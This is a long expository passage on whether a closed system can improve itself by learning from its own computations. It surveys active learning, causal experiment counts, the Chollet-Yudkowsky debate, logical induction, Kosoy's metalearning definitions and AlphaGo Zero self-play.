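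The number of observations needed also depends on how much information each one supplies. One reading from an instrument with 1,024 equally likely readings supplies as much as ten yes-or-no answers, so two readings could be enough. But if each yes-or-no answer has an 11 per cent chance of being wrong, it supplies only about half a bit, and the scientist needs at least 40 answers.

### Finding a question that halves the possibilities

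Machine learning researchers study a version of this problem called active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. A passive learner instead receives random examples, each with the right answer attached.

In the standard case, the learner is looking for a threshold. Suppose an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows whether a sample melts at one temperature. A learner that picks temperatures at random needs roughly 1,000 tests to find the melting point to within a degree, because few tests fall near it. An active learner tests 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and needs about ten. In general, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), an active learner on a threshold problem can achieve with log₂ m + 1 questions what a passive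 learner achieves with m examples, so 21 questions match 1,048,576 examples.

This saving depends on having questions that split the possibilities evenly. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes a case with no such questions. Exactly one of n points is positive, and the learner can ask about only one point at a time. Each "no" eliminates a single possibility, so in the worst case every learner needs about n questions. Similarly, opening a combination lock with 1,048,576 codes takes about 524,000 attempts on average, however intelligent the person trying, unless the lock is badly made and clicks when one of its dials is right.

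Sometimes good questions exist only for a learner who can create new examples. Wang and Dughmi imagine dots along a curve and a hidden straight line that separates the positive side of the plane from the negative. If the dots form a ring and the line cuts off just one of them, a learner who can ask only about the dots has the combination-lock problem again. But outside the ring the line cuts off a wide region, so a learner who can ask about any point in the plane can home in on the line by repeated halving. Similarly, a scientist with a workshop can make a specimen that distinguishes between theories better than any she could choose from a museum collection.

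*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that exponential savings like this mostly appear when the hypotheses are fairly simple and the errors in the answers are of a favourable kind. Good questions could therefore save at most the difference between 20 experiments and 524,000 in the example, and may save much less in a messy field such as medicine.

### Watching and acting

Observations of the usual kind cannot settle some questions, however many there are. Suppose the archive contains records of a million mice. Forty per cent have both a certain gut bacterium and a certain illness, 40 per cent have neither, 10 per cent have only the bacterium, and 10 per cent have only the illness.

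Two models produce exactly the same percentages. In the first, the bacterium causes the illness. Half the mice pick up the bacterium by chance, and the illness develops in 80 per cent of the carriers and 20 per cent of the others. In the second, the illness lets the bacterium grow. Half the mice fall ill by chance, and the bacterium then establishes itself in 80 per cent of the sick mice and 20 per cent of the healthy ones. More records like these, however many, could not show which model is right.

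An experiment can easily tell the two explanations apart. A researcher tosses a coin for each mouse, giving it the bacterium on heads and keeping the bacterium out on tails. If the bacterium causes the illness, about 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second will fall ill. If the illness comes first, about half of each group will. The coin toss matters because it replaces whatever normally determines which mice have the bacterium.

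The scientist in the room isn't always stuck at this point. The records may include dates that show which came first, or the archive may describe an old experiment in which somebody gave half the mice an antibiotic. A third variable can also reveal the direction of a cause. Rain and a garden sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have run. If two things are unrelated in general but become related once we know a third, then under standard assumptions both are causes of the third or of something that affects it.

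Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, the researcher may randomise as many of the variables as desired and observe the rest. The number that is always enough, and that is necessary in the worst case, is

log₂ N + 1 (rounded down if it isn't a whole number)

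The method resembles the twenty questions. For example, eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and not the other, which shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. The fourth "experiment" is observation without interference. It is needed because the first three all randomise variable 111, and randomising a variable hides whatever normally influences it.

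For 1,024 variables the formula gives 11 experiments. A researcher who can randomise only one variable at a time may need 1,023. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover cases in between. By their formula, a laboratory that can control at most 16 of 1,024 genes at once needs up to 191 experiments.

These results assume that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that the sample is not biased. Living cells have many feedback loops, so a biologist should expect to need more experiments than the formula gives. The formula also doesn't give the number of mice needed for each experiment, which must be large enough to show reliably which variables depend on which.

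A closed system can work out the best schedule of experiments, but it can run them only on things inside itself, including its own programs. It can switch parts of a program on and off at random and see what changes, which is a real intervention and needs nothing from outside.

### Chollet and the need for experience

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

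Chollet objected to the idea that intelligence is a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without changing its surroundings. In his view, a mind, its senses and its environment have to develop together. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few ways to use the gift. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

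The theorem is true but gives little reason for pessimism, as Yudkowsky shows with an old rule for predicting coins. Someone who has seen M heads and N tails, and at first considered every degree of bias equally likely, should give the next toss this chance of landing heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails one chance in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about two chances in three. A learner who considers every possible sequence of tosses equally likely will still say fifty-fifty after a thousand heads in a row. The theorem's average assumes a world in which that learner is right. In our world, where a thousand heads in a row usually mean the coin is biased, the rule does far better than that learner, and it does only slightly worse if the coin is fair. A person does better still by also noticing repeating patterns such as heads,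 tails, tails.

Chollet is more convincing when he says that a mind needs experience to turn general ability into skill at a particular problem. Yudkowsky agrees that it needs some, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. If an AI could learn to control an octopus's body in three days, he argues, the need for experience would hardly hold it back. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the amount needed is small. Three days may be far too short to learn about a disease that takes thirty years to develop.

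They also disagree about what is holding AI research back. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck". Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers in a simulated world who think 1,000 times as fast as they do now and have computers, but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might progress 50 times as fast, with the rest of the speed-up lost to waiting for their computers. Even if that figure is wrong, it is hard to believe that thinking faster would make no difference, particularly because machine learning experiments mostly run on computers, whereas a cell biologist in the same position would soon be able only to theorise.

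### Could anyone deduce relativity from a falling apple?

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's boldest claim. He took it to mean that three frames of a falling apple would make Newton's law of gravity look very likely, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would give general relativity a decent probability.

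titotal agrees that the first few frames are worth a lot. From the way the patterns on a turning apple shift and disappear at the edges, a very intelligent observer could infer that there are solid objects in a three-dimensional space. A third frame could show that the apple is accelerating. But the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. More pixels don't necessarily help either. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records no more of interest than a toy one.

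The hard part is getting from "the apple accelerates downwards" to "masses attract each other". Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. In ten seconds, gravity alone would move each apple sideways by about a billionth of a metre. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction between them, which looks like evidence against Newton. The observer could explain the fall more simply by supposing the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10^25 times as massive as the apple.

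Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody does an experiment like that by accident. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity takes even better measurements. The traditional evidence includes a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the slight bending of starlight that passes close to the sun.

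titotal then reveals that the two pictures illustrating the post, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics. No law of gravity, Newton's or Einstein's, had any part in making them.

One commenter on the post denied that Newton's theory is the natural starting point. Newton's theory and general relativity predict nearly the same force between apples, and anyone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces can write general relativity as a single short equation. It is much harder to calculate with, but that does not make it a more complicated theory. titotal conceded that relativity may have been the simplest explanation for Einstein, who knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but saw no reason why it would be the simplest for an observer who had only three pictures.

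Another commenter argued that a few images seem to contain more than enough information to single out the basic laws of physics, because the images contain megabytes and the laws might take less than a kilobyte to write down. The reply was that an observer also needs what the commenters called bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels. These have to specify that there is a camera near the surface of a planet that has apples. They are probably much longer than the laws, though nobody in the discussion knew how long. An observer who prefers the shortest combination of laws and bridge rules might settle on the wrong laws because they make the bridge rules shorter.

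Other commenters thought that the light in the picture would be more informative than the fall. Shadows, reflections and the bending of light in drops of water might lead to the laws of electromagnetism, and those might lead to relativity. titotal pointed out that a webcam records only red, green and blue totals for each pixel, so it discards most of the spectrum. A spectrograph, which measures light at many wavelengths, would make the task much easier.

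One commenter asked whether titotal meant that no physically possible superintelligence could do it, or that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could not. Most of the argument about gravity between apples applies to both kinds of reasoner. If the pixels do not depend on whether masses attract each other, no reasoner can learn from them whether masses do. The argument about bridge rules is less decisive against an ideal reasoner, which could compare every combination of laws and rules. No real machine could do that.

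Much of the dispute also depends on what it means to deduce a theory. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration. This is believable, because Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it, and a mind that explored mathematics thoroughly enough could write down Einstein's equation without a camera. But it would also write down many other equations, and three frames of an apple would give it little basis for choosing between them. titotal concludes that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, but not without them.

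### Chiang's programmer and the three reserves

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a different doubt in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. Chiang imagines an AI with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast as a person for a year. In a passage that *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes, he likens the AI to an ordinary person who spends a century shut in a room, working on one programming task. He sees no reason to expect that this would produce a better mind.

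Chiang compares self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions for a machine. Suppose somebody writes a new compiler that produces very fast programs, and translates it with an old one. The new compiler runs slowly, but the programs it produces are fast. If it then translates its own source code, the result is a compiler that also runs fast. This is a real improvement, and it needs no outside information. But translating the source code a third time produces the same program again, because the code has not changed.

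This is a good description of a system that applies a fixed method to itself, but less so of one that can change the method. The programmer in the room can rewrite the source code, measure the result, and use what worked to guide the next rewrite, which no ordinary compiler does. The reply to Chiang makes two other points. The first is that someone who could not raise an IQ of 300 to 350 in one step might still raise it by one point, fifty times. This assumes that the steps do not get harder, which is what is in dispute. The second is that an AI can run on more computers, whereas a person cannot attach a second brain. This is right, but a closed system has only the computers it started with.

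Chiang argues instead, as quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*, that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole". Chollet had said much the same. Hall had drawn the opposite lesson from the scientific community, which he thought engineers could copy in machines.

In 2023 a commenter on the reply to @atroyn argued that recursive self-improvement does not depend on predicting hidden coin tosses, because an AI starts with three unused reserves:

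- **Inferences it has not drawn.** An AI that knows the axioms of mathematics does not instantly know all the theorems.
- **Data it has not read.** At the time, the commenter believed, no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.
- **Plans it has not tried.** An early AI is unlikely to be doing every remote job in the world while starting countless new projects.

A closed system can use the inferences freely, and in mathematics it will never run out of them. Time is the only constraint.

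A system cut off from outside information can use unread data only if it already had the data when it was cut off. For a scientist with a copy of everything, that is still an enormous archive. Watching 100,000 years of video in fifty years would mean playing it at 2,000 times normal speed, so a faster mind would learn much more from the same archive. But the archive is finite, and it can't be used to decide between two theories that predict the same records.

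The system cannot find out whether most untried plans work, because somebody has to carry them out and see what happens. It can simulate a plan, but the simulation will be wrong wherever the system's knowledge of the world is wrong. It can test plans that concern only its own programs and hardware, such as making its code run faster or splitting a problem among many copies of itself on the computers it already has, though it cannot buy more. It can also prepare plans for later. If the door ever opened, a scientist who had used the time well might hand over a schedule of 11 experiments on 1,024 genes, instead of the 1,023 experiments a less careful scientist would have requested.

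## Learning from one's own computations, 1967 to the present

The scientist in the locked room can always draw more conclusions from the archive. Drawing one looks like learning, since the scientist then knows something new. But the standard mathematical theory of learning from evidence can't represent this kind of learning, and people have been trying to fix that since at least 1950.

### Why standard theory leaves nothing to learn by thinking

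In Bayesian theory, a reasoner gives every statement a probability and updates it with Bayes' theorem after each observation. The probabilities must also be consistent, so if A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this rule is with the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the statement is true, it is true as a matter of logic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must then be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

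Bayesian theory assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would know the factors of 2^67 − 1 on first seeing the number, and would learn nothing by running a program because it would already know the output. The theory can therefore describe what someone learns by looking at a coin, but not what Cole learned in 1903 by factoring 2^67 − 1.

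The assumption causes trouble in ordinary science too. In the standard theory, as Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence E confirms a theory T for a given person if

P(T given E) > P(T)

Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein calculated in 1915 that general relativity would produce it. Physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory. But a fact that everybody already knows has a probability of 1, and under Bayes' theorem such a fact cannot raise the probability of a theory. The new fact in 1915 was that general relativity implied the discrepancy, and Einstein learned it by calculating.

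The statistician Leonard Savage gave another example in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi can obey the theory only by calculating the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the bettor could win. In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hacking counted only the outcomes that are possible as far as the bettor knows. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may treat all ten values as possible, although logic allows only one, but must rule out the other nine after calculating it.

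I. J. Good, who described the ultraintelligent machine, had recognised the problem by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation alone, and chess was one of his examples. A chess program might put White's chance of winning at 60 per cent after one second's analysis and at 85 per cent after a minute. The position and the rules have not changed, and the program has received no new data.

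These proposals allow a reasoner to be uncertain about logical facts, but they don't determine how uncertain it should be. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the conjecture, but they had no accepted rule for deciding how much more.

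### A 2014 proposal to learn new axioms

In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong suggested that an agent could learn stronger mathematical theories from experience. The proposal started from Chaitin's theorem, which limits what a fixed set of axioms can prove. In its example, which measures programs and knowledge in kilograms, an agent with a 10-kilogram program learns 10 kilograms of facts. With 20 kilograms in total, it can prove general theorems about how a 12-kilogram agent would behave. It can therefore trust that agent, hand over its data and shut down. The successor has a stronger theory, needs less data to reach the same conclusions, and can repeat the process sooner.

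The stronger theories would come from a method Turing studied in his doctoral thesis. One starts with ordinary arithmetic and adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, then the axiom that this larger system is consistent, and so on. With each new axiom, one can prove that more programs will never stop.

One commenter asked where the evidence for such axioms would come from. A complete and reliable list of the programs that never stop, like Yudkowsky's light in the sky, could not exist in a computable world, because anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while checking the list for it. Such a world therefore provides no new information about halting.

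The contributor replied that an agent can still collect evidence. If a program has run for a very long time and seems to be in an ever-growing loop, it probably won't stop. Another commenter pointed out that the longest-running small programs look exactly like this until they stop. Such evidence may justify raising the probability of an axiom, but not treating it as certain. Collecting it doesn't require outside observation, because a closed system can run the same programs.

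Another objection, much like Mahoney's, was that an agent able to prove what its successor will do must already be at least as powerful as that successor. The contributor answered that the new agent would compress its data better and so learn from fewer examples. This is a good answer, but the proposal assumed too readily that an agent can trust its successor. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried giving agents an axiom that lets them trust future versions using the same proof system. They ran into the Löbian obstacle: an agent with this axiom can justify blatantly terrible decisions.

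### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at MIRI, found a precise way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is treated as the statement's probability, so 30 cents means 30 per cent. While a separate process slowly proves theorems, imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. Each trader is a program that works out its trades in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time doesn't grow too fast as the days go by.

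The logical induction criterion is that

no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for one large n after another. A trader who sells one share in each receives 30 cents per share and pays out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents. After a thousand sales have been settled, the trader has made about $200, and the profit keeps growing. The criterion rules out profit that grows without limit in this way, so the price in a market that meets it must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits.

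The criterion also keeps prices consistent with one another before anyone knows the answers. Suppose a slow program will output a single number, and shares in "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" both cost 70 cents. A trader who sells one of each receives $1.40 and will pay out at most $1. If such mispricing keeps recurring, the trader's profits will grow without limit, which the criterion rules out.

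The paper gives an algorithm that produces suitable prices. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, limits each one to a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, however the unsettled statements turn out. Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change smoothly as prices change. If the large trader would buy a share at 10 cents and sell it at 90, then at some price in between it does neither.

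Many properties follow from this one criterion:

- **Consistency.** In the limit, the probabilities obey all the laws that a logically omniscient reasoner would obey.
- **Patterns.** If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the market learns to expect this, often long before anyone could run the program on the inputs concerned.
- **Self-knowledge.** The market comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

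A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that, given enough computing time, the same reasoner is also a universal learner from ordinary data, like Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

The market receives no information from outside, since its traders are programs and the theorems follow from axioms fixed at the start. Its probabilities still improve, and they become accurate before the proofs are found. Logical induction thus shows that one can define learning from computation alone without contradiction, which had been in doubt for decades.

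The algorithm requires a very large amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. A market could therefore meet it after setting absurd prices for a million years, far too long to be useful to a scientist, as long as it recovered afterwards.

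### Metacognitive agents

Kosoy makes four criticisms of logical induction. It guarantees good beliefs, but an agent needs to achieve its goals. It gives no useful rate of learning, and it receives theorems in a fixed order, which is bound to be astronomically inefficient. It doesn't account for whether the available resources are enough to run the computation. It never uses what it has learned to improve how it learns.

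Kosoy's attempt to do better is the metacognitive agent, which has an external interface to the world and an internal one for running programs. The agent can be uncertain about a program's output, so its hypotheses can describe mathematically impossible worlds, such as one in which 2^67 − 1 is prime, until a calculation rules them out. A hypothesis can also cover many programs at once, for example by specifying that a certain program outputs 0 for every even input.

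Beliefs about computations can be linked to beliefs about the outside world. The hypothesis "the world behaves as program P does" is short, even if P would take far longer to run than the agent has time for. An agent can therefore hold exactly the right hypothesis about a computable world much larger than itself and still be uncertain about what P will do next. It needs observation to find out which program is right, but after that it can also improve its predictions by running programs.

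Kosoy introduced the internal interface partly to deal with traps, which are actions that do permanent damage. Suppose that one of two buttons leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, and nothing shows which is which. No learner can be sure of doing well, because the only way to find out is to press one. Running a program is usually safer. If the agent has a model of the world it can run, it can try both buttons in the model thousands of times and look for general rules about which actions are safe. But those rules will only be as good as the model, and a model that contains no information about the buttons will not help.

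An agent that chooses which programs to run can sometimes learn very quickly. Researchers have studied this for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read a string of symbols and answer yes or no. For example, a seven-state machine can tell whether a binary number is divisible by 7. There are nearly 10^14 ways to build a seven-state machine that reads binary strings, but known methods can identify the right one within a few hundred questions. These methods need the learner to be able to run the machine on any string it chooses, and also to propose a complete description of the machine and, if it is wrong, receive a string on which it fails.

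A metacognitive agent can answer the first question by running a program. Nobody is there to answer the second, but the agent can test its description on random strings, or keep making predictions and treat each mistake as a counterexample. Counterexamples matter because a machine that accepts only one 40-bit password looks the same as a machine that rejects everything until the agent happens to try that password, and there are about 10^12 to try.

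### Choosing between two planners

Suppose an agent has two planners, programs that look for a series of steps leading to a goal, and a verifier that checks whether a plan works. Planner A solves 70 per cent of a certain type of problem within a set time and planner B solves 60 per cent, but the agent doesn't know these rates. It generates n problems at random, runs both planners on all of them, and adopts the one that solves more.

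On each problem, A's score minus B's is 1, 0 or −1, and the average is 0.1. The agent can choose wrongly only if the average over its n problems is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of this:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−n × 0.1² / 2)

For n = 600 the right-hand side is exp(−3), or just under 5 per cent, so about 600 runs of each planner are enough to pick the better one with 95 per cent confidence. This number is high because the inequality allows for any pattern of successes. If the two planners' successes are independent, about 120 problems are enough. If A were better by only one percentage point, the inequality would require about 60,000 runs of each planner.

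No outside data enters, because the planners, the verifier and the method of generating problems already determined all 1,200 results. A closed system has to use a pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness, but this makes no practical difference unless a planner does unusually well or badly on the generator's pattern.

The test reduces the agent's regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best policy for its true environment. Over the next 100,000 problems, an agent that knew the success rates would use planner A and solve about 70,000. An agent that picked a planner by tossing a coin would solve 65,000 on average, a regret of 5,000. After the test, the agent can expect to solve at least 69,500, so its regret is at most 500, plus whatever it loses by running the test.

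The same method works for choosing among many planners. If there are a thousand, and the best leads all the others by ten points, about 2,000 problems are enough to find it with the same confidence. But running every planner on every problem would take two million runs, so the agent should drop the weakest ones early.

Kosoy points out that regret depends on what one compares the agent with. If a safe opens when somebody enters the prime factors of a 1,000-digit number, a logically omniscient agent would open it at once. Compared with that agent, any real one would have a large regret for as long as the safe stayed shut, and no feasible method of learning could prevent it. At the other extreme, a standard that ignores what the agent could find out by running programs is easy to meet, but an agent could meet it without ever testing its planners. Kosoy's standard lies between the two. It requires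 the agent to exploit true hypotheses about computations if they belong to the set it can learn, and it doesn't penalise the agent for not knowing the rest.

### When one discovery speeds up the next

The agent that chose planner A has become better at planning. Whether it has also become better at improving itself depends on what it uses the planner for. Suppose that designing a better planner means solving five planning problems in a row, each with the usual chance of success. An attempt succeeds about 8 per cent of the time with planner B and about 17 per cent with planner A. What the agent learned from its own computations therefore reduces the expected number of attempts needed for its next improvement from about 13 to 6.

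In 2018 Kosoy wrote that extremely rapid growth through recursive self-improvement was an intriguing idea with little rigorous support, and gave it low priority. In Kosoy's account, the performance of an AI's first algorithm might already scale almost as well as possible. The AI would then improve itself by fitting the algorithm to its particular hardware. Each gain would speed up the search for the next, but improvement would be limited by the best possible implementation. Kosoy left open whether growth could be exponential for a while before reaching that limit.

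In a 2023 talk, Kosoy presented a formal definition of "recursive metalearning", which applies to changes in how an agent learns as well as to faster code. In outline:

1. The agent has a set of hypotheses about computations, and each has a measure of complexity. Call one of them Θ.
2. Θ comes with a prior over more specific hypotheses that are compatible with it. This prior describes what to expect next if Θ is true.
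3. A program represents this prior, so the agent can have beliefs about it as it can about any other program.
4. From this, one constructs a "metahypothesis", which states roughly that the belief represented by the program is correct.

An agent is recursively metalearning if it satisfies a good enough bound on regret for its set of hypotheses, and if the set also contains a metahypothesis for each hypothesis that is not much more complex than the original. If a hypothesis in the set is true, such an agent must be able to learn it and also learn to use it in later learning.

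The definition could be circular, because a metahypothesis is a belief about the outputs of programs and is itself represented by a program. Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a belief with the required property exists. But the definition doesn't provide an algorithm or specify which limit on regret is good enough. It makes the goal clearer but doesn't show that an agent with feasible computing requirements can reach it.

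In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that existing self-improving agents mostly follow rigid procedures, which fail to carry over to new types of task and don't keep up as the agents become more capable. They want agents to evaluate and adapt their own ways of learning. A later system from Meta tries to do this. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a test in which agents developed on paper reviewing and robotics were moved to Olympiad mathematics. After 50 more rounds of improvement there, they scored 0.630 on a measure of performance gained. Agents that came from an earlier system and could not change how they improve scored 0.0.

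What the agents learned in two subjects sped up their progress in a third, which is the kind of effect Kosoy's definition requires. But this is only one instance of transfer. The agents also run on language models trained on a great deal of human writing about mathematics and programming, so the result doesn't show how much of the skill came from their own experiments.

### Is there always more mathematics to learn?

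Even a very good learner stops improving when there is nothing left to find. The theorems of Gödel and Turing support the impression that mathematics is inexhaustible, but Kosoy wants a theorem that is more specific about what remains. It is easy to prove that for every true and computable hypothesis about computations, another true one contains at least one more bit of information, but an agent can get that bit by memorising one more output, which hardly counts as discovering structure.

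Requiring infinitely many new bits does not help either. Consider all the programs that begin "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0". There are infinitely many of them, and an agent that memorises the single fact 2 + 2 = 4 can predict them all. Kosoy therefore proposes a stricter condition:

for every true hypothesis, there is a more specific true hypothesis that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observations to the first.

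Whether a rule is new structure or a detail to fill in depends on what the agent already believes. For example, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, so 13 qualifies (4 + 9) and 7 does not. An agent that already believes only the remainder matters can fill in the rule from two observations: 5 is 1 + 4, and 3 is not a sum of two squares. An agent that treats every prime as a separate question could check a million primes and still have no prediction for the next one, so for it the rule is new structure.

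Kosoy thinks the condition very probably holds for mathematics but has not proved it. If it does, a closed system could go on finding new patterns forever, and no store of memorised results would make them unnecessary. The conjecture doesn't imply that the patterns will be useful, or that the system will have enough computing power to find the next one. AM stalled in number theory, where mathematicians have been finding new patterns for more than two thousand years.

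### Is self-improvement a special case of learning?

The thesis is false if self-improvement means any change a system makes to itself for the better. Chiang's compiler, for example, gets faster without learning anything. The thesis is much more plausible for recursive self-improvement. To keep getting better at finding improvements, a system has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Unless it already knows which changes are good, it has to find out from something, such as a proof, a test or a simulation.

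A closed system can improve with almost no gain in Kolmogorov complexity because it learns from results it had not yet computed. Smaller improvements tend to be harder to find, since detecting a one-point advantage takes a hundred times as many tests as detecting a ten-point one. What a system learns in one subject may also be useless in another. Eurisko, for example, won at Traveller but found no powerful new heuristics for number theory.

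The thesis could be trivially true if every use of a computed result counted as learning. Kosoy's version avoids this because it requires an agent to keep its regret within a limit, which an agent may fail to do. This version also rests on three assumptions that do not always hold.

One condition is that the system has a verifier. Without one, the agent with two planners would have 1,200 plans and no scores. It could use one planner to judge the other's work, but it would miss any mistake that both make. A closed system can check plans that involve the outside world only against its own model.

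The learner also needs a suitable prior, because every test covers a limited range of cases. Planner A may be better at ten-step problems and worse at thousand-step ones. No number of short tests can determine whether it is without an assumption about how performance changes with length. Even a good prior cannot make everything learnable. Kosoy gives the example of a password that the learner has to guess, which is the same problem as the combination lock.

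Finally, Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, though even a harmless run uses time that the scientist in the room cannot get back. An internal experiment can also corrupt the records a system learns from, as when Eurisko's H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Running experiments on isolated copies reduces this danger. Adopting a change permanently is riskier, and in 2018 Kosoy suggested that an AI should at first only propose changes to itself, with an explanation, and leave the decision to a human adviser. An AI that relied on an adviser would be an open system.

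A proof that no computationally feasible agent can be recursively metalearning, for any useful set of hypotheses, would count heavily against the thesis as an account of real machines, and so would consistent failure in experiments. Researchers could give two copies of a system the same computing power and the same verifier, and let only one use part of its time to test and change its own methods. If that copy never caught up with the other in any of a wide range of subjects, learning from one's own computations would be a poor route to self-improvement. If it overtook the other on the tasks but took just as long to make each later improvement, it would have learned something but not become better at learning.

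## Self-play in games and what it shows about information, 2017 to 2026

Board games come close to a controlled test of what a system can learn from its own computations. The rules are exact and determine who has won, and a program can play as many games as its hardware allows without outside data. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after training partly on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started by playing at random.

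### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network reads a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update its average for every move along the line.
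2. **Play.** The program chooses a move according to how many simulations began with it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and then works out the winner from the rules.
3. **Training.** The program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 20 per cent and move B 50 per cent. The search finds a strong reply to B, so 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations start with A. Training then pushes the network's probability for A towards that share, 75 per cent. In similar positions later, the network will give A a high probability immediately, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

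The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large weights

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum runs over all moves, where π is the probability the search gives a move and p is the probability the network gives it. The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search gives high probability.

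AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, so its network's estimates are worthless at first. The only reliable information is the result of each finished game, which the program computes from the rules. Everything it later learns about Go comes from those results and from search.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

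Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and eventually favored some new ones. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

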